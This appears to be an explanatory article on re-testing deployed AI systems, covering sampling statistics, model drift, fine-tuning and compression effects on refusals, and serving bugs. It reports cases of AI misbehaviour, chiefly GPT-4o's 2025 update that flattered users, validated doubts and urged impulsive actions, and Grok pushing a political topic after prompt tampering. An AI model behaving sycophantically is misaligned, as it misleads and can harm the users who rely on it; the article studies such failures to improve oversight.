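# Re-running and Sampling Evaluations of AI Systems After Deployment

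## What a release test measures and what it leaves out

Evaluation after deployment means testing and measuring an AI system that people are already using. It supplements the release test, which a developer runs before a system, or a new version of it, reaches users. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that release tests are now common and valuable, but take place mostly in controlled settings that cannot account for the dynamics of real use. Evaluation after deployment addresses this limitation by re-running tests when something changes, grading real conversations, and monitoring figures such as error rates while the service runs. Knowing exactly what a release test measured helps explain why a good result goes out of date.

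### The system under test

Users always encounter a model as part of a larger system, although people talk about testing "a model". *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a customer-support assistant that handles a refund dispute. Such a system is built on the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Serving software loads the weights onto processors and runs users' requests through them, many at a time. Settings control how the model's calculations become text, including how much randomness goes into choosing words. The operator adds a system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. Tools let the assistant look up an order, issue a credit or pass the case to a person. The system also retrieves data, such as the refund policy and the customer's account history, and adds it to the text the model reads. All of this together is the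 configuration, meaning everything that determines the system's behaviour at a given time.

An operator may not know its own configuration in full. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents (models that write and run programs on their own) 584 times on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They fixed every agent's version and every model's name, but the companies hosting the models still chose which build to serve, and the builds, load and routing could change at any time.

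A test suite is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with rules for scoring the answers. A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer passes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares the three kinds of grader. Programs are cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they reject correct answers that take an unexpected form. Models can grade free-form text, although their verdicts vary and must be calibrated against human ones. Human experts' verdicts are the standard for both, but experts are slow and expensive.

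A faulty grader can distort a test score. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model inside a less restrictive agent program, the same weights scored 95%. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing automated graders' judgements with human ones on a representative sample and making tests resemble real use as far as is practical.

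### The gap between the test and the users

Suppose that a grader g marks each output as a pass or a failure, and write f_c(x) for the probability that configuration c fails on input x. The average of f_c(x) over inputs drawn from P, the mix of prompts in the test, is the failure rate R(c, P). A release test estimates this number. Users experience a different one, R(c′, Q), where c′ is the configuration now running and Q is the mix of requests that they actually send. Adding and subtracting R(c, Q), the failure rate that the old configuration would have on today's requests, splits the gap into two parts:

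R(c′, Q) − R(c, P) = [R(c, Q) − R(c, P)] + [R(c′, Q) − R(c, Q)]

The first bracket is the part due to changed inputs, and the second is the part due to the changed configuration.

A small invented example shows how the parts behave. Suppose the refund assistant receives only two kinds of request.

| | Order-status questions | Refund disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test suite (P) | 90% | 10% |
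| Share of today's requests (Q) | 60% | 40% |
| Failure rate of the tested configuration (c) | 1% | 5% |
| Failure rate of today's configuration (c′) | 1% | 10% |

A perfectly precise release test would give a failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. Users experience a failure rate of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. The old configuration would fail on 2.6% of today's requests, so the changed inputs account for 1.2 percentage points of the gap and the changed configuration for 2.0.

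How much of the rise is attributed to each change depends on which change is made first. If the team changes the configuration first and keeps the old inputs, the failure rate rises only from 1.4% to 1.9%. The configuration then accounts for 0.5 points and the inputs for 2.7. Both splits are arithmetically correct, and they differ because the two changes interact. The new configuration is worse at refund disputes, which are now four times as common. The second split matters more in practice, since a team that re-runs its old test suite after an update sees only the 0.5-point rise.

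The formula adapts what *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes as the standard way to break down a fall in performance. The paper considers a predictive model that stays the same while the world changes, so the second part of its breakdown captures changes in how inputs relate to correct outcomes. If a shop shortens its refund period overnight, a refund assistant's previously correct answer becomes wrong, and that loss also belongs in the second bracket. The paper adds that averages can hide large changes within groups. In its illustration, a model that predicts hospital readmissions is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. That difference may not matter clinically, but the change within some group of patients could be large enough to harm them.

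A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a system's tests and the inputs it now receives. Many researchers use the term more broadly. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), for example, also includes changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers. To separate the two kinds of change, one has to compare that relation before and after the shift, and the paper states that this is possible only for inputs that occur in both periods. If customers begin to send photographs of damaged goods and the test suite contained only text, the release test doesn't show how the old configuration would have handled them. The losses from a shift can be large even when the task looks unchanged. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the agents' improved programs kept only a third of their gain when the researchers scored them on flights from 2007 instead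 of 2006.

### Why identical runs give different results

The quantity f_c(x) is a probability because the same configuration can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Much of this variation comes from sampling. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the token with the highest score. In a toy example with four candidate tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that the highest-scoring token has an 87% chance of being drawn at temperature 0.5, 64% at temperature 1 and 45% at temperature 2. The model calculates each new token from the text so far, so one different draw can change everything after it. In the refund dispute, the outputs for looking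 up the order and escalating to a human differ by only a few tokens.

Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis from an AI company, traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can alter the order in which the processor adds numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one the model picks. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same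 effect when a server handles a prompt alone and then as part of a batch. Tools add more variation, since a web page or a database may change between two runs.

Scores can differ by several percentage points between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents in twelve combinations of model, agent program and temperature, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and one agent at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. Results on individual tasks are even less stable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0.

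Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested six pairings of agent and model. They found that repeated runs of a typical pairing under identical conditions differed more than the averages of the six pairings did, so a ranking based on one run of each is close to worthless. Users experience the same inconsistency. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

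The usual remedy is to run each task several times and average the results. Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute because it changes the configuration being tested. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one model, DeepSWE-preview, was run in the same agent program at two temperatures. It solved 31.4% of tasks at its developers' suggested temperature of 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

### How precise a pass rate is

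Suppose that the refund assistant's test suite had 1,000 prompts and that it failed on 14 of them, a pass rate of 98.6%. A different 1,000 prompts of the same sort would have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error describes how far the sample's pass rate typically falls from the population's:

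SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of prompts. For the assistant, the standard error is √(0.986 × 0.014/1,000), which is about 0.0037, or 0.37 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the pass rate, from 97.9% to 99.3%. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The corresponding interval for the failure rate is 0.7% to 2.1%, or roughly 70,000 to 210,000 failures in 10 million conversations. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many prompts.

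In the invented example, the new configuration would score 1.9% on the old inputs. That is inside the interval, so a team could easily mistake a real loss of quality for noise. The 4.6% that users experience is far outside it. The team could not foresee this from the interval, which covers only random variation in which prompts were sampled, for the old configuration and the old mix of inputs.

Even within those limits, the formula often understates the uncertainty because it assumes the questions are independent. Ten rewordings of one complaint carry less information than ten separate complaints. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, when the calculation accounted for related questions. Repeated runs help up to a point. In one of his examples, answering every question twice cuts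 the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

A tester therefore has to decide which rate the interval should describe. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second accuracy needs a wider interval, and two models may differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly in general. Such intervals are not hard to compute. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, computes them from a table of test results using only methods that are decades old.

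The formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures. With p equal to 1, the standard error is zero, which would imply that the system is perfect. The correct method is to find the highest failure rate r that still leaves a 5% chance of n clean results in a row. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Zero failures in 1,000 tests therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%, which is compatible with 30,000 failures in 10 million conversations. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 tasks as a good start for a team's first test suite. That is sensible for catching the large effects of early changes, but 50 clean results leave an upper bound of about 6%. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean results on prompts that resemble what users send.

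### Where release tests are strongest

Random samples of ordinary conversations are a poor way to look for very rare faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations through a new model. OpenAI does not expect this method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rare and severe risks, the company still relies on tests designed to be difficult or adversarial.

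Such tests can find rare failures that a random sample would probably miss. If one conversation in a million contains a certain kind of request, and the assistant gives dangerous advice on one in ten of those, the failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, whereas a hundred prompts of exactly that kind would produce about ten failures. The distance between P and Q is deliberate here, but it has drawbacks. The failure rate in the test does not show how often users will meet the problem, and a model may recognise a contrived prompt as a test and behave differently. But the developer learns that the fault exists and can repair the system or hold it back before users see the dangerous advice.

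## Changes to the model and to how it is served

The company that hosts a model can replace its weights, or the software and hardware that run them, overnight and without any action by the operator. Operators also change models themselves, by training them further or compressing them to save memory. Any of these changes turns configuration c into c′ and can move the failure rate from R(c, Q) to R(c′, Q), even if the product's name stays the same.

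### Fixed versions and moving names

Some model names refer to one fixed version, which OpenAI calls a snapshot. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* recommends snapshots to developers who want to "lock in" a model's behaviour. Other names always point to the newest version. For example, chat-latest points to a model currently used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved this name to a newer version on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and each time it recommended other models for use in products. If a team last tested its product on chat-latest in early June, its results were four updates out of date by December.

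The form of a model's name does not show whether it refers to a fixed version or to whichever version is newest. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the names of fixed versions used to include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, while the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 pointed to the newest dated version. Anthropic has left out the date since the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to a fixed version even though it has no date. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the names sonnet, opus and haiku point to the latest version unless an administrator chooses a specific one. Anthropic warns that if no specific version is chosen, a new release can break Claude Code for users whose accounts lack access to the new model.

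Choosing a fixed version only postpones change, because hosts retire old models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 2 June 2026 that it would remove several older image models on 1 December. Operators who had built on them had six months to move to a replacement, which needed its own release test.

Fixing the model version also leaves other parts of the configuration free to change. Anthropic promises never to alter the weights behind an existing name, but it may update the request router, the safety classifiers that screen conversations, and the code that selects tokens. If behaviour shifts under an unchanged name, Anthropic considers such an update the most likely cause. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding images. The fix left the model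 names unchanged but made test results from the first three days obsolete, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

### ChatGPT's drift in 2023

Researchers can send the same questions to two versions of a model and compare the answers, because hosts keep old versions available for a while. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Some of GPT-4's results improved sharply and others worsened sharply.

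| Task | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes a program that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52% | 10% |
| The same, after removal of any text that is not code | 52% | 70% |
| Answers questions that it should decline | 21% | 5% |
| Answers medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Answers questions that combine several facts | 1.2% | 37.8% |

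Random variation between runs was too small to explain such changes. On a survey of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, whereas two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%.

Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, arguing that a model may have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. Capabilities come mostly from the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat for a given model. Developers regularly do further, cheaper training that changes how the model behaves.

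The prime-number task shows how easy it is to confuse the two. In the first version of the paper, every number tested was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". A test made only of primes therefore gives the March version a high score and the June version a low one.

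Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from this balanced test. The March version classified about 70% of these composites correctly. This does not necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had excluded composites with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A simple rule that calls these numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the balanced test, the same as the March version. The result therefore shows a drastic change in GPT-4's answers, but it is weak evidence that the March version could work out whether a number was prime.

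On the programming task, the June version was more capable than the older one, but its output was less usable. It wrapped its programs in marks that display code neatly in a chat window, and the automatic judge rejected programs that contained them. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved more problems than the older one. A company that fed the output straight into other software would still have seen its product break. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point, and add that the continued existence of a capability is little comfort to users who need new prompts to reach it. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes OpenAI's concession that year that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". The distinction between behaviour and capability matters to an operator mainly when choosing a repair, because a new prompt or a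 few lines of code can often restore lost behaviour, while lost capability calls for a different model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes these updates and why one went wrong. Each update begins with new post-training, the stage that shapes how a model converses. The model first learns to imitate good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Teams test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate for release.

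The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). User ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

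Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the existing rewards give a frank answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and two changes each give the flattering answer 2 extra points. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 1 point, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 1 point, and training begins to favour it. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal.

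OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual review. The results of its offline tests, which run on stored prompts before users see the model, were generally good. An A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of others, suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI went ahead because of the A/B result, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

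The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had rewarded the model partly for earning good ratings, so one would expect it to earn them whether it had become more helpful or merely more flattering. The testers' unease was separate evidence, because the model had not been trained to satisfy them.

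The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. It blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

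In its fuller account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It also promised to

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good;
- let volunteers try some updates before launch;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its offline and A/B tests;
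- check more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles for their behaviour;
- announce even subtle updates, together with their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

The new sycophancy tests guard against a repeat of the same fault. The company's promise to act on testers' impressions matters more for faults that no one has written a test for yet, but outsiders can hardly check whether the company keeps it.

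### Fine-tuning by customers

Operators can also change a model's behavior unexpectedly by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a particular task. If a retailer fine-tunes a model on a few thousand harmless customer conversations, the model may still become less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this across languages. They prepared 1,000 harmless English prompts with responses, translated them into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models on each language separately. They evaluated 357 models, including the originals, repeat runs and versions trained with different settings. For each model, they measured the share of 440 harmful requests it complied with.

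Before fine-tuning, Gemma-3-1B complied with 30% of the harmful requests in English. Fine-tuning on harmless English examples raised this to 66%, and on harmless Hindi examples to 77%. With a gentler training setting, the figures were 44% and 45%. Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, but also with fewer ordinary ones, which suggests that fine-tuning damaged the model's general abilities. Fine-tuning the larger Gemma-3-4B on Portuguese examples made it comply with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. Fine-tuning it on languages other than English generally lowered its compliance in English, so a team that tested only in English could conclude that the model had become safer.

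The size of such effects depends partly on the grader. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese and gave it 291 harmful requests in each language. An automatic safety classifier flagged 17.9% of the Korean answers, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning, with no detectable change in English. Leaving out the Korean examples made no detectable difference to the rise.

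Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing which model had written them. All three found more harmful answers after fine-tuning, but they measured increases only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. One author had detected no increase in earlier readings. The classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts, so it may have reacted partly to a new style of writing. A grader that agreed well with people on the original model can therefore become less accurate when the model changes, and the difference between two test scores will then reflect grading error as well as real harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* likewise reports that harmless fine-tuning can appear to lower or raise safety, depending on the benchmark and grader.

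Training a model again with the same data and settings does not produce the same model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama-3.2-1B complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. An operator that retrains its model every month therefore needs to test every new copy.

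To find the cause, the researchers also trained the model on its own answers to the same questions. Compliance with harmful requests rose far less than when they used answers written by people. This suggests that unfamiliar content or formatting, rather than the training process itself, causes most of the increase.

### Compression

Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, so that it takes up less memory and often runs faster. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and is about a quarter of the original's size. Teams often check the quality of a compressed copy's answers and assume that it is still as safe as the original.

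*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on 51 combinations of model and compression format. In nine of them, measured quality improved or stayed within two percentage points of the original, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a compressed copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8 points higher on a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate fell by 68 points. The study used language models as graders. A second grader, from a different company, relabelled 11,470 of the results and confirmed all nine cases. The study covered only fairly small models.

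Compression can weaken or strengthen a model's refusals. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found shifts in opposite directions in two models, and no shift in either when a different tool made the 4-bit copy. The number of bits is therefore not enough to predict the effect, and Kaya concludes that each compressed copy must be compared with its original.

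A host can also use compression without changing the weights. While a model writes, the server keeps intermediate results for the text so far in the key-value cache. Storing them with fewer bits frees memory for more users. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured refusal rates on 320 harmful requests at several levels of cache compression. Gemma-2-9B refused about 72% of them even with a 3-bit cache, but only 13% with a 2-bit cache.

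Many individual answers can change while the average barely moves. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 36% to 33%, but the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused. New refusals of other requests offset most of that loss. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt would reveal these changes, which are not visible in the overall rates.

### Faults in the serving software

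Users can receive worse answers even when nobody intended to change the model. Three overlapping bugs degraded Claude's responses between August and September 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces each to the infrastructure that serves the model. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own optimised software.

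The first bug began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which unintentionally misdirected more requests. The hourly share peaked at 16% on 31 August.

Misrouting even a small share of requests can affect many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one go to the wrong server. Anthropic found that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message during the incident. The router also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people received poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

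A second bug, which began on 25 August, corrupted the choice of tokens on servers with Google's TPU processors. A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others received code with obvious errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change that caused it.

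The third bug involved top-k selection, the step in which the software finds the most probable candidates for the next token. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they deployed code that fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

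The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processor. This bug sometimes made Anthropic's fast, approximate method of top-k selection return completely wrong results. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. If the bug drops the first, the software rescales the others to 60%, 30% and 10%, and a token that should have appeared 6% of the time becomes the most likely choice. The bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

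Anthropic confirmed the third bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the pattern. Engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. They then switched to an exact selection method and accepted a small loss of speed.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases, which send a change to a small group first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. The benchmarks were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and finished the task. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random inconsistency. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problems.

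Averaging is also part of the explanation. Suppose misrouting raised a request's chance of failure by 20 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.16 points, less than half the standard error of the 1,000-prompt test in the earlier example. In the worst hour it would rise by 3.2 points, no more than coding agents' scores can vary between identical runs. A benchmark could detect even this larger rise only if its prompts passed through the same router as users' requests.

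Canary groups also have limits. They reveal a fault only if the measurements taken on them detect it. The load-balancing change of 29 August was ordinary and did harm only because of a routing error that had been present for more than three weeks. The selection fault depended on batch size, so a small trial might not have reproduced the conditions that triggered it.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from normal variation, and it did not connect a sharp rise on 29 August with that day's change. Detailed reports from users eventually helped the company isolate the bugs, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and developed tests that better separate working from broken software. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on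 the systems that serve real users and to build better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

Some outside engineers thought these measures relied too much on testing the whole model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes one commenter, Mike Hearn, on the apparent absence of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against a known correct result. The criticism is fair for the selection fault. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so engineers could have compared the two outputs directly, without a grader or sampling error. Such a test would still have needed realistic conditions, because whether the fault appeared depended on the batch size, the operations that ran before and after it, and whether debugging tools were switched on.

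## Changes to prompts, tools and retrieved data

Besides the user's latest question, the refund assistant's model receives the system prompt, the descriptions of its tools, the documents it has retrieved and the conversation so far. An operator or an outside company that runs one of the tools can change any of these in minutes without changing the model's weights.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing language-model applications, warns that small changes to a prompt can alter the format of the output so that the software receiving it can no longer read it. Automatic format checks catch such faults quickly. Drops in quality are much harder to find when the answers are still well formed, as Anthropic learned in the spring of 2026.

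### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called the models directly.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. The company expected this loss but wrongly assumed that users would accept it. It made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed with the default. On 7 April, Anthropic restored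 high effort as the default because users had said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that the model can later refer to why it made an edit or called a tool. The server also caches the processed text between requests, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, but after a period of inactivity it discards the cache and has to process the whole history again. From 26 March, if a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning one time and then go back to keeping everything.

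A bug deleted Claude's older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

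The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It did harm only in resumed sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Finding the cause took more than a week, and two unrelated experiments made it harder. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

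The corner case was normal use for some customers. In a commentary with the same title as the postmortem, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A test suite that starts every task in a new session cannot detect this kind of fault, however many tasks it contains.

The third change was a line in Claude Code's system prompt, which Anthropic added when it released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, the line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each.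 One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Coding agents' scores can differ by 3% between identical runs, so the earlier tests could have missed a 3% drop even if they had covered the right tasks (the section on re-running test suites gives the number of tasks needed to detect one). The evidence against the line is also limited, because engineers who run many evaluations may get one bad result by chance. The same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not exclude it.

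### Why the decline looked random

The dates in the postmortem imply that Opus 4.6 users had quite different experiences depending on whether they chose high effort themselves and whether they resumed old sessions.

| Type of use | 4–25 March | 26 March–6 April | 7–9 April | 10–15 April | 16–19 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, new sessions | Less thinking | Less thinking | Normal | Normal | Word limits |
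| Default effort, resumed sessions | Less thinking | Less thinking, lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Normal | Word limits |
| High effort, new sessions | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Word limits |
| High effort, resumed sessions | Normal | Lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Normal | Word limits |

Two users would have disagreed about when the problem began, what its symptoms were and whether it had ended. For several days in the middle of the period, none of the three faults was active. A count of all complaints combines these different histories, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

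Averaging also weakens the signal, as it did with the misrouted requests of 2025. Comparing resumed sessions with new ones would show the bug's full effect, but an engineer has to think of making that comparison.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public version. Changes that might make the model less capable will also go through a trial period and a gradual rollout. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who considered it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one, and who thought users should at least be told. Anthropic's listed remedies do not include a commitment to notify users of every change.

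### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

A prompt change can also cause harm within hours. xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. According to xAI's statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone changed its prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

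xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one went around it, as the company admitted in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed the change and promised further checks. Tests that start only when an engineer submits a change for review offer no protection here. Tests that run on a schedule against the live system might.

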